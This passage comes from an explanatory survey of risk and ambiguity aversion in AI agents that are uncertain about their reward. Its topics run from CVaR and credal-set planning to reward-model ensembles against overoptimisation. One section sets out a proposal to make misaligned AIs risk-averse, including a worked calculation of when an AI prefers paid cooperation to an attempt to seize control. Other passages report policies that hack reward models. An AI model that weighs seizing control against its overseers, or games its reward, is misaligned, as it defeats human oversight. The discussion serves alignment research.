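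The same argument applies to rewards, since CVaR doesn't depend on whether a low return comes from the transitions or from the reward hypothesis. The factor $\delta$ then changes the reward posterior. But the taxi can change its route as it learns about traffic by driving, whereas Alice's robot would have to commit to a plan that it can't improve by acting. Rigter and colleagues' search also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task.

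### A single penalty in offline learning

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) applies the same idea to offline reinforcement learning, where agents tend to exploit errors about situations the data don't cover. Earlier risk-averse methods used one technique for this problem and another for chance. The paper replaces both with a single penalty on uncertain outcomes.

They train several neural network models on the data. During simulated runs, the agent draws a batch of possible next states from these models and moves to one of the worst, as judged by its current value function. Next states differ in value if an outcome is noisy or if the models disagree about it, so the agent learns to avoid both. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma_A$ and the models' predictions have a standard deviation of $\sigma_E$ around their average, then under simplifying assumptions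 CVaR lowers the value in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Treating all uncertainty alike can make an agent give less weight to its ignorance about the reward when outcomes are noisy. With CVaR over the worst 10% of cases, a $\sigma_E$ of 4 lowers an action's score by 7.0 if there is no noise, but by only 3.5 if $\sigma_A$ is already 3. Such an agent would care less about Alice's possible objection on ground where it is also likely to slip. A penalty on the variance doesn't have this effect, because the two variances add.

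In two of their tests, outcomes depended on chance and the goal was to do well in the worst 10% of runs. In one, the agent had to exchange a sum of money at a fluctuating rate before a deadline. In the other, it chose doses of two HIV drugs for simulated patients. The table includes an earlier method, CODAC, which handles the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

| Method | Currency: worst 10% | Currency: average | HIV: worst 10% | HIV: average |
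|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single penalty | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| No penalty | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| One model, so chance only | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| Separate techniques (CODAC) | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |

In the currency task, caution lowered the average return by about a fifth, and nearly all of the benefit came from the aversion to chance. In the HIV task, caution also improved the average, although the results without it varied greatly between training runs. The single penalty is simpler than separate techniques and did well on both tasks, though it isn't always better. On simulated robots with no chance outcomes, training often broke down without the penalty. On noisy robot tasks whose data mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, several neutral methods did better.

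This method needs the most care when the reward is unknown, because the agent picks bad next states, not bad rewards. If its models all predict that the robot will go to the same place and differ only in what Alice thinks of that place, picking the worst next state changes nothing. An engineer could have the agent pick the worst sum of reward and next-state value instead, but this would bring back the per-step pessimism.

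A bigger problem is that the data contain recorded rewards, and if those come from the proxy, every model will learn the proxy. A thousand recorded lava crossings without a penalty would lead all the models to predict no penalty for crossing lava. With no recorded crossings, the robot would probably avoid lava, but mainly because it couldn't predict where it would end up. Rigter and colleagues also chose the degree of caution by testing policies in the actual environment, which requires a measurable return.

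### Attitudes learned from training data

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) change the agent's training experience without changing its objective. They build on meta-learning, in which an agent with a memory trains on many related tasks. Such an agent normally learns to maximise expected return given what it has seen, which makes it neutral to both risk and ambiguity.

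To make it averse to chance, they tilt the training environment against it. If an action naturally leads to outcome $o$ with probability $T(o\mid a)$, the training environment uses

$$\rho(o\mid a) \;\propto\; T(o\mid a)\,e^{\beta V(o)}$$

where $V(o)$ is the agent's own current estimate of the outcome's value and $\beta$ is negative. At $\beta = -0.2$, a robot that values a good crossing at 10 and a slip at 0 would slip on 88% of its training attempts on the wet slope. It would learn to value the slope at 1.19.

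For ambiguity, they train an ensemble of agents on familiar situations. The agents' value estimates are similar in those situations and tend to differ in new ones. A top-level agent receives these estimates as input and trains on some additional situations that are new to the ensemble. If those situations usually turn out badly, it learns to avoid situations where the estimates differ.

In one experiment, the agent chose between two urns of ten marbles each. The ensemble was trained on red, white and green marbles, worth −1, 0 and 1, and the top-level agent was also trained on blue ones. The agent then had to choose between a safe urn worth 0 and an urn containing yellow marbles, which were new to both the agent and the ensemble. Disagreement within the ensemble rose with the number of yellow marbles. As it rose, the agent chose the safe urn more often if blue marbles had been worth −1, and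 the urn with yellow marbles more often if blue ones had been worth 1 or more. In a grid world, agents with bad experiences of novelty likewise picked up fewer marbles of a new colour, but they also missed a few good marbles of familiar colours.

This may not be ambiguity aversion. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that no single prior can explain Ellsberg's results. But an agent for which every unfamiliar thing has turned out badly has reason to expect the same of the next one, and that belief alone would produce the same choices here. The method can therefore also teach an ambiguity-neutral agent a sensible prior about unfamiliar things.

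For Alice's robot, that prior would have to come from her. She could give her true opinion of some terrains that her proxy doesn't cover, and the robot could learn from these how often its unfamiliar options are bad. It couldn't learn this without such examples, because an ensemble trained on the proxy would show only where the proxy is hard to predict.

### A driving task with both kinds of caution

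Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, argue for setting ambiguity aversion and risk aversion separately. Their rule uses a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that fit the evidence well enough. It guards against the worst distribution in the set and the worst outcomes under that distribution. One parameter controls the size of the set, and another controls what share of the worst outcomes counts. The rule reduces to ordinary CVaR if the set contains only the best estimate, and to maxmin expected utility if every outcome counts.

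They test it on a car that plans a route from past data. The short road takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of trips end in a crash. The detour takes 26 steps and is safe. The reward is 40 for arriving, −1 per step and −8 for a crash, so the short road has an expected return of 20.4 and the detour returns 14. The data contain 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell and between 1 and 50 of each hazard cell.

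Three agents plan from these data:

- The point-estimate agent maximises expected return, using the observed crash frequencies as the true probabilities. It keeps crossing the hazard and crashes on about 27% of trips. More data don't help, because the short road really is better on average.
- The second agent uses the same estimates but maximises CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes. It takes the detour once the data show the danger. With few observations, it often drives into the hazard because it has seen no crash there and so estimates the probability at zero. Even after eight observations, a hazard cell has a 43% chance of having shown no crash.
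- The credal agent applies the same CVaR to a range of crash probabilities. If it has seen no crash in a cell, the top of the range is 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. It never crashes, however much data it has.

The credal agent takes the detour however much data it has, but its reason changes. At first it does so because the crash probability might be high, and after seeing a lot of data it does so because it dislikes a known 27% risk. An agent averse only to ambiguity would switch to the short road once it was sure of the odds. Whether switching is a mistake depends on whether the passenger accepts the risk.

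Löhr and colleagues give their car the true reward. Suppose instead that the hazard cells are lava, which never damages the car, and the only doubt is whether Alice minds. With each crossing, the car learns that it can get through but nothing about her wishes, so the range of possible penalties is as wide after fifty crossings as after one. If that range includes a heavy penalty, the credal agent takes the detour on every trip. If Alice does not in fact mind, it loses 18 each time.

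## The case for leaving risk attitude to the designer

It may be for the designer, rather than the car, to decide whether a 27% risk of a crash is acceptable. If she sets the penalty for a crash high enough to reflect how much she dislikes gambling on one, the expected return already includes her caution, and a car that adds its own would be counting that risk aversion twice. On this view, the agent should maximise expected return.

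### Counting caution twice

Suppose a designer's utility for $m$ dollars is $\sqrt m$, so she values an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing at 25 dollars. She gives the agent this utility function as its reward, so winning brings a return of 10. But an engineer who wanted a careful agent has also programmed it to take the square root of every return before averaging. It values the gamble at the amount $m$ for which

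$$\sqrt{\sqrt m} = \tfrac12\sqrt{\sqrt{100}} + \tfrac12\sqrt{\sqrt{0}}$$

which is 6.25 dollars. The agent would take a sure 7 dollars over the gamble, although the designer would turn down anything below 25.

The engineer's square root would have been correct if the designer had written her reward in dollars. The table gives the agent's value for the gamble in each case.

| Reward | Agent averages the returns | Agent takes square roots first |
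|---|---|---|
| Dollars, $m$ | 50 | 25 |
| The designer's utility, $\sqrt m$ | 25 | 6.25 |

The agent gets her value of 25 only if the square root appears exactly once, either in the reward or in the decision rule.

Part of this argument carries over to ambiguity aversion. Ending up with nothing because the agent misread her is as bad for the designer as ending up with nothing through bad luck, and her utility function already reflects how bad it is. So if the agent trusts its posterior and has put all its reward hypotheses on a common scale, a plain average over them includes all the caution she wants. But her utility function doesn't indicate how far to trust the posterior, so the argument doesn't apply to ambiguity aversion based on unreliable odds. It also doesn't apply to the owner of a thousand robots whose utility is concave in the fleet's average return. No single robot's reward contains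 the owner's attitude to risk, so building it into the robots doesn't count it twice.

### Utilities and scores

The argument works if the reward is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, derived from the designer's choices between lotteries. Many rewards are not derived this way. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, distinguishes two readings of utility. On the formal reading, utility is whatever measure represents a person's consistent preferences, so its shape reflects any dislike of risk. On the substantive reading, utility measures how valuable an outcome is or how well it meets a goal, and anyone who maximises expected utility must be neutral about risks to value itself.

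Thoma argues that engineers usually adopt the substantive reading. They write an objective function that scores how well the agent meets its goals, then build the agent to maximise the expected score. This commits them to risk neutrality, often without anyone having considered it.

In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, and at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. If all lives count equally, the natural score is the number of people saved, and an agent that maximises the expected score chooses the gamble, even if the chance is only 34%. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the certain rescue even after reflection, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. If a designer with that attitude writes a reward of one point per life, the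 reward doesn't include her caution, so an agent that adds risk aversion counts that caution only once.

Tests in an environment without chance can't show which kind of number a designer has written. If every route has one definite return $G$, the route with the highest $G$ also has the highest $\sqrt G$, so rewarding either one leads to the same behaviour. Inverse reward design assumes an answer, because it models the designer as judging each proxy by the expected true reward of the behaviour it produces. If a robot infers Alice's reward in this way and then penalises chance outcomes, it contradicts the model it used to infer that reward.

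Some people have attitudes to risk that no utility function can represent. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, discuss a case that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a sure 1 million dollars to a lottery with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$, with money in millions, and the second requires the reverse.

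The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows both preferences. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. For a lottery with two outcomes, the value is

$$u_{\text{low}} + r(p)\,(u_{\text{high}} - u_{\text{low}})$$

where $p$ is the probability of the better one. With $r(p) = p^2$, a coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100 is worth $-100 + 0.25\cdot300 = -25$, although its expected value is 50. If 1 million has utility 1 and 5 million has utility 2, the sure million is worth 1 and the first lottery 0.99, while the 10% chance is worth 0.020 and the 11% chance 0.012. These values match what most people choose.

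A designer who follows this rule and has linear utility for money also values the even chance of 100 dollars at 25. But her utility function is $m$, so an agent that uses it as a reward and takes the expected value will value the gamble at 50. The agent also needs her $r$ to act on her preferences. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep utility and risk attitude separate for a similar reason. One person may avoid a restaurant because the food is bad, and another because they might not get a table, but a single number for each option doesn't show which reason applies.

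### Doubt about the designer's own risk attitude

An agent may know that the reward should reflect the designer's attitude to risk without knowing what that attitude is. Suppose her utility for $m$ dollars is equally likely to be $m$ or $10\sqrt m$, and the agent must choose between a sure 40 dollars and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing.

| Option | Utility is $m$ | Utility is $10\sqrt m$ | Average | Worst case |
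|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 40 dollars | 40 | 63.2 | 51.6 | 40 |
| Even chance of 100 or 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The neutral agent takes the sure 40 dollars, and the maxmin agent takes the gamble. Ambiguity aversion therefore exposes the designer to more risk, even though one of the two hypotheses is that she strongly dislikes risk. Both hypotheses assign the same values to 0 and 100 dollars but different values to every amount in between. The gamble pays only 0 or 100 dollars, so only the sure payment has an ambiguous value.

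A milder aversion does not always have this effect. With a square-root $\varphi$, the sure payment is still worth 51.0 and the agent takes it. With an exponential $\varphi$, the agent switches to the gamble once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.024.

The result also depends on the factor of 10, which gives 100 dollars the same reward under both hypotheses. Without it, the second hypothesis gives 6.3 for the sure payment and 5 for the gamble. The maxmin agent then takes the sure payment, and the neutral agent, whose averages are now 23.2 and 27.5, takes the gamble. Both choices have reversed, although nothing about the designer has changed. If the agent instead compares certainty equivalents in dollars, the sure payment is worth 40 under both hypotheses, and the gamble is worth 50 under the first and 25 under the second, so the maxmin agent again takes the sure payment. Dollars seem a sensible scale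 when every outcome is an amount of money, but a reward for crossing lava or grass has no such unit.

### Safety margins in the proxy

Designers can also put caution into the proxy directly. Someone who wants a robot to stay half a metre from a wall may write one metre to be safe, and someone who mildly dislikes damaged grass may write a heavy penalty for it. Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's errors have no systematic bias, so the robot takes the padded number at face value. If it then plans for the worst reward hypotheses, it pads the number again. (This is a different mistake from charging twice for estimation error.)

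The remedy is to include the margin in the model of how the designer writes her reward. Let $c$ be the true penalty for a grass cell and $\tilde c$ the one Alice writes:

$$\tilde c = c + k + \varepsilon$$

where $k$ is her safety margin and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Suppose the robot's prior for $c$ has mean 2 and variance 1, the error has variance 1, and all the distributions are normal. If the margin has mean $\bar k$ and variance $s^2$, the robot's estimate is

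$$\hat c = 2 + \frac{1}{1 + 1 + s^2}\,(\tilde c - \bar k - 2)$$

Suppose Alice writes a penalty of 6. A robot that ignores margins estimates the true penalty at 4. If it knows she always adds 2, its estimate is 3. If her margins average 2 but have a variance of 2, her number is weaker evidence, and the estimate is 2.5. A robot that ignores the margin and then adds one posterior standard deviation for safety plans with 4.7, far above both corrected estimates.

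The robot can't infer the size of the margin from the written penalty alone, because a true penalty of 6 with no margin and a true penalty of 4 with a margin of 2 are both written as 6. It needs other evidence, such as Alice's notes or her answer to a question. A margin also covers only the hazards that the designer thought of, so the robot shouldn't be less careful about lava because the penalty for grass includes a margin.

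### Learning risk attitudes from behaviour

If a designer can't state her attitude to risk, an agent might infer it from what she does. Most methods for inferring rewards from behaviour assume that people minimise expected cost. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) instead models a person as using a coherent risk measure. It extends a paper that Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues published earlier that year. Coherent risk measures range from expected cost to worst-case cost and include CVaR. Each one equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions, so an agent can learn a person's attitude to risk by learning that set.

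When the costs are known, the algorithm starts with all possible distributions and uses each observed action to remove those inconsistent with that action being the person's best choice. In a simple simulated system, the estimated set came close to the true one after about 20 observed decisions.

Singh and colleagues tested a version of the approach on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. The method could imitate driving styles from highly risk averse to risk neutral, using about a minute of driving per person. It also predicted the drivers' behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible.

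Judging a choice by its highest expected cost over a set of probability distributions is maxmin expected utility with costs in place of utilities. A large set can therefore mean that the driver dislikes chance or is unsure of the odds. Singh and colleagues present this as an advantage because one model covers both attitudes. The model is less helpful to a robot that must choose between the wet slope and the lava field, since the two attitudes rank those routes differently.

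Costs are also hard to separate from risk attitudes when both are unknown, because a driver's choices depend on the product of each outcome's cost and the weight the driver gives it. A driver who acts as if the expected cost of a crash were 10 could be giving a weight of 1% to a crash that costs 1,000, or 10% to one that costs 100. Singh and colleagues describe a way to recover the two parts approximately, but can't guarantee it will work.

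Caution can also be counted twice here. Suppose a crash has a true chance of 1%, and a risk-averse driver assigns it a cost of 100 and a weight of 10%. A method that assumes the driver is risk neutral will infer a cost of 1,000. If an engineer then makes the agent as risk averse as the driver, it will act as if the expected cost were $0.1\cdot1{,}000 = 100$, ten times the driver's own figure of 10. The engineer should use a risk-neutral planner if the reward was learned by assuming neutrality, and the learned risk measure if the reward was learned together with one. The neutral pair can still go wrong when the odds change. If a crash has a 50% chance, the driver can't give it ten times that weight, but the inferred cost is still ten times too high.

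*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents a way to learn a person's value function from their behaviour. The function can take forms from prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and care more about losses. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) does something similar by asking questions. But even an accurate description of how someone reacts to risk may include habits they would rather an assistant didn't copy.

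### Whose risk attitude an assistant should follow

Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two kinds of assistant. A proxy agent represents its user, much as a personal assistant writes emails in an employer's name, and copies the user's risk attitude. The developers of an off-the-shelf tool set or limit its risk attitude, and users choose from a menu, as they do with conservative and aggressive pension funds.

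Whether the proxy agent or the tool is better depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If caution is only a strategy for having enough money, the client has lost nothing, which favors the tool. But if the client also minds having their savings put at risk, the adviser has harmed them despite the profit, which favors the proxy agent.

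Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards treating an AI agent as a tool whose risk attitude the developer sets. Some users would choose reckless agents, and developers share responsibility for what those agents do. Measurements of users' risk attitudes are also unreliable, because hypothetical choices between lotteries predict real behaviour poorly and different methods give inconsistent results for the same person. They suggest asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and using the answer to assign them to a broad class of risk attitude. A risk-neutral agent wouldn't suit most people. In lottery experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition.

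When the person's attitude is unknown, Buchak proposes choosing as if they had the most risk-averse reasonable attitude. She compares this to a carpool driver who finds the back seat belts broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to drive anyway, but not to have the belts repaired and arrive late. If the reasonable attitudes in the money example are $m$ and $10\sqrt m$, under her principle one would choose the sure 40 dollars over the gamble. Unlike the maxmin agent's choice, this choice doesn't depend on the utility scale, because it is based on the more cautious attitude rather than the lower utility.

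Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle treats exposing someone to a loss as worse than depriving them of a gain, which is itself a strongly risk-averse view. If the agent takes a sure 30 dollars for someone who is risk neutral, that person gives up 20 dollars on average and has grounds for complaint.

The number of decisions also matters. Thoma supposes that someone must set a policy for a hundred independent rescues like the one above. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. She concludes that an agent acting for a company or regulator that controls many such decisions should be risk neutral in each one, whereas an agent acting for an individual may need to be cautious. Following individual users' risk attitudes will almost certainly lead to worse results overall, but following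 the company's imposes choices that users could reasonably reject. Her argument for neutrality doesn't apply to a mistaken reward, because all copies of the agent would share the mistake, as with the thousand robots.

Giving the agent the right person's utility may still not be enough. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* studies agents whose run ends when their resources are exhausted. The threat of termination can make such an agent more cautious or more reckless than the person it works for, who may not face that threat.

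### Risk aversion as a safeguard

All of this assumes that the agent is trying to serve its designer. But training could produce an AI with goals its developers never intended. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers guard against this case by training AIs to be risk averse about their own resources, such as money and computing power, and paying them for their work. An AI with the wrong goals might then prefer a modest but reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize control.

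The proposed utility function for wealth $w$ has constant absolute risk aversion:

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

This is the exponential curve from the smooth ambiguity model, applied to chance outcomes for the agent's own wealth. Utility never rises above 1, however much the agent owns. With $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar, 100 dollars has a utility of 0.63 and 500 dollars has a utility of 0.99.

Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it almost unlimited wealth and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay the $x$ dollars they have promised for cooperation. Rebellion then has an expected utility of about 0.5, and the AI cooperates if

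$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x > 100\ln 51 \approx 393.2$$

An offer of 394 dollars is therefore enough. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, this is about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI would want more than half of everything it could seize, even if it were certain of payment. If $\alpha$ were 10,000 times smaller, the offer would have to be 3.94 million dollars, which people might still be able to afford for a very capable system. But if the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, no offer is enough.

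Forethought argues that such an AI could remain useful because its caution is about its own wealth, not its user's. Hedge funds face the same problem with traders who are cautious about their own money, and they design bonuses that encourage the traders to take risks with the fund's. One of the proposed training methods builds in this separation. Developers pay the AI during training so that the utility of its total pay $A$ rises in proportion to its return $G$. If it starts with nothing and there is no discounting,

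$$1 - e^{-\alpha A} = \beta G$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a return of 4.5 earns about 60 dollars and a return of 9 about 230. When an AI is trained for the highest expected return, a sure 4.5 counts as equal to an even chance of 9 or 0. In money, a sure 60 dollars then counts as equal to an even chance of 230 dollars or nothing, so the trained behaviour is risk-neutral about return but risk-averse about pay. It doesn't follow that the AI will come to care about the pay, since an AI that cared only about the reward would behave the same way during training.

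The exponential form also keeps the AI from becoming bolder as it gets richer. Repetition doesn't make the AI risk-neutral either, because a hundred independent copies of a gamble have exactly a hundred times the certainty equivalent of one. The amount of aversion also matters, because with a much higher $\alpha$, the AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing 10 dollars to a 51% chance of getting 394 dollars by cooperating.

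Developers can realistically train only on small gambles, so the safeguard depends on whether risk aversion carries over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to make risk-averse choices at low stakes and tested it at astronomically high ones. Forethought describes the transfer as substantial but imperfect. But answers about hypothetical gambles are weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do with a real chance to take control.

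This kind of caution serves a different purpose from the caution of an agent that is unsure what its designer wants. Alice's robot tries to value outcomes as she does, so any caution she doesn't share is a mistake. Forethought's safeguard is for an AI that doesn't share its developers' goals, and the AI's risk attitude doesn't have to resemble anyone's. Forethought concedes that it seems unwise to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. The safeguard also doesn't count the designer's caution twice, as long as her reward and the agent's wealth are separate quantities.

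If an AI cares only about human welfare and can turn each dollar into one unit of it, the AI is as averse to risks to welfare as it is to risks to its wealth. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it would reject a near-certain gain in welfare of any size to avoid a one in 100 million chance of losing 2,000 units. The loss has a utility of about −485 million, so it contributes about −4.85 to expected utility, while the gain can contribute at most 1. Forethought therefore advises against combining this attitude to risk with the goal of maximising welfare, and considers it better suited to AIs that follow instructions within fixed constraints.

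## What experiments with learned reward models show

A penalty for uncertainty about the reward helps only if it is large where the reward model is wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly with language models, by comparing policies that optimise a penalised reward with policies that optimise the average estimate.

### The gold-model test

The standard experiment comes from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who in 2023 used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Researchers train smaller proxy models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of responses, optimise a policy against the proxies, and score the policy's responses with the gold model. The proxy score keeps rising, but the gold score often rises at first and then falls, a pattern called overoptimisation. Some experiments use a different final judge, such as a stronger language model or the answer key to a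 set of maths problems.

Researchers optimise the policy either by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, or by best-of-$N$ selection, which generates $N$ responses to each prompt from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. A larger $N$ puts more pressure on the proxy and worsens the optimizer's curse. In experiments reported in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), best-of-$N$ came close to the best possible trade-off between expected reward and KL divergence from the original policy, so it is not a weak form of optimisation.

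These experiments nearly always report an average, such as the mean gold score or the share of correct answers, which is what a neutral designer wants to maximise. A penalty that improves this average has probably corrected a bad estimate. An ambiguity-averse designer would accept a lower average to get a better result if an unfavourable reward hypothesis turned out to be true. A test with a single gold model can't measure that trade-off because it has only one true reward. These experiments don't test risk aversion either, because an average doesn't measure how much results vary by chance.

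### Reward-model ensembles in 2023 and 2024

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model 7 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance, all versions of the multiplier formula.

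For best-of-$N$, they generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt. All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The plain average avoided overoptimisation only with clean labels, while the two pessimistic rules avoided it with both.

Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only with a small KL penalty on the policy (coefficient 0.01). With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a KL penalty 20 times as large, and the policy performed worse.

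A penalty helped most when the labels were noisy. But Coste and colleagues weighted the variance by 0.5 in best-of-$N$ because that gave the best gold score, and a neutral designer would have chosen the weight the same way.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how much the members of an ensemble need to differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each into five reward models for each task. The 25 reward models for each size and task were almost equally accurate on familiar data. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Ensembles that varied the pretraining generalised better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning, and both did better than a single model.

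The minimum did worst of the combination rules tested. It is especially vulnerable to arbitrary zero points, since each reward model can have a different zero point for every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by training each model to keep the sum of its scores for the two responses in a pair close to zero.

None of the ensembles eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in an ensemble made similar mistakes, so combining them didn't correct these mistakes.

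According to Hahami and colleagues, Dorka's 2024 method, which did not use an ensemble, trained a model to predict a distribution of rewards for each response and then optimised the policy for the lower quantiles. The spread of the distribution probably reflects variation in the training labels more than gaps in the data. If so, the method is closer to risk aversion about how people will react than to ambiguity aversion about which reward is true.

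### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an ensemble's scores can't reveal an error that all its members share. Suppose five reward models all give a long response 8 and a short one 6. The long response may really be better by 2, or every model may overrate the long response by 3, in which case the short one is better by 1. The scores are the same in both cases, with no disagreement between the models.

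Suppose each of $J$ reward models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors have an average correlation of $\rho$. Then the variance of the average's error and the expected disagreement between the models are

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big)}_{\text{error left after averaging}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

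The variance left after averaging and the variance that appears as disagreement add up to $\sigma^2$. With five models and a correlation of 0.5, averaging leaves 60% of the variance, and the other 40% appears as disagreement. A penalty on disagreement therefore responds to the part of the error that averaging has already cancelled. It can still help if the average tends to overrate the responses that the models disagree on. In tests with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models.

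They also compared the rules directly. They had a 360-million-parameter language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, and scored the answers with five reward models.

| Rule for combining scores | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Average | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Average minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
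| Perfect selection | 44 |

A difference of one problem could easily be due to chance. This is the most direct test so far of whether a penalty beats the average. It provides no evidence that a penalty does better, but it is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and it covers only one task and one weak generator.

Poor uncertainty estimates may be part of the problem. Afrin and Shihab cite Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving's finding that a reward-model ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways of estimating this uncertainty and finds that the model's size and starting weights matter most. Most earlier studies started from general language models and could have done better with models already tuned to predict rewards. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), existing methods, including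 ensembles, are usually better than choosing at random which predictions to trust, but not consistently across datasets.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise a response for being unusual, whether or not reward models disagree about it. They freeze a reward model and record its internal activations at one layer as it processes ordinary responses. They then train a small network to predict those activations. The network predicts well for responses like the ones it trained on and badly for strange ones, so its squared error can serve as a measure of uncertainty. From the $N$ candidates, they select the response $y$ to prompt $x$ with the highest

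$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big\lVert P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $T$ the actual activations, $P_\theta$ the predicted ones and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty.

In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote between 1 and 512 answers to each question. The small network trained only on answers to GSM8K problems, so the harder problems of MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard were new to it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$ and at $N = 512$.

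| Selection by | GSM8K: best | GSM8K: 512 | MATH-500: best | MATH-500: 512 | BigBench-Hard: best | BigBench-Hard: 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty prevented much of the damage that a large $N$ causes. On the two unfamiliar collections, though, ignoring the reward model entirely worked best, which suggests that its reward estimate was bad. Even an agent with no aversion to ambiguity would have shrunk the scores almost to zero and chosen the most familiar response if it had known how uninformative the scores were there.

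Some of the gain may come from demoting answers that ignore the required format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Accuracy also depends on which features the small network predicts. With the best penalty strength, accuracy on GSM8K at $N = 512$ was 81.0% when the network predicted the reward model's activations and 74.9% when it predicted those of a random network.

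Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simplified setting, in which responses are independent random vectors and the true reward is a linear function of them. Under strong assumptions about the reward model and the small network, the expected advantage of their rule over ordinary best-of-$N$ grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$. If true rewards are normally distributed, the true reward of the best of $N$ responses grows at the same rate, so ordinary selection keeps losing a sizeable share of the possible gain. The penalised rule also falls short of the best response, but by an amount that becomes negligible relative to that response's reward as $N$ grows. The theorem concerns expected true reward, so a neutral designer would again welcome the result.

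### Pessimistic direct preference optimisation

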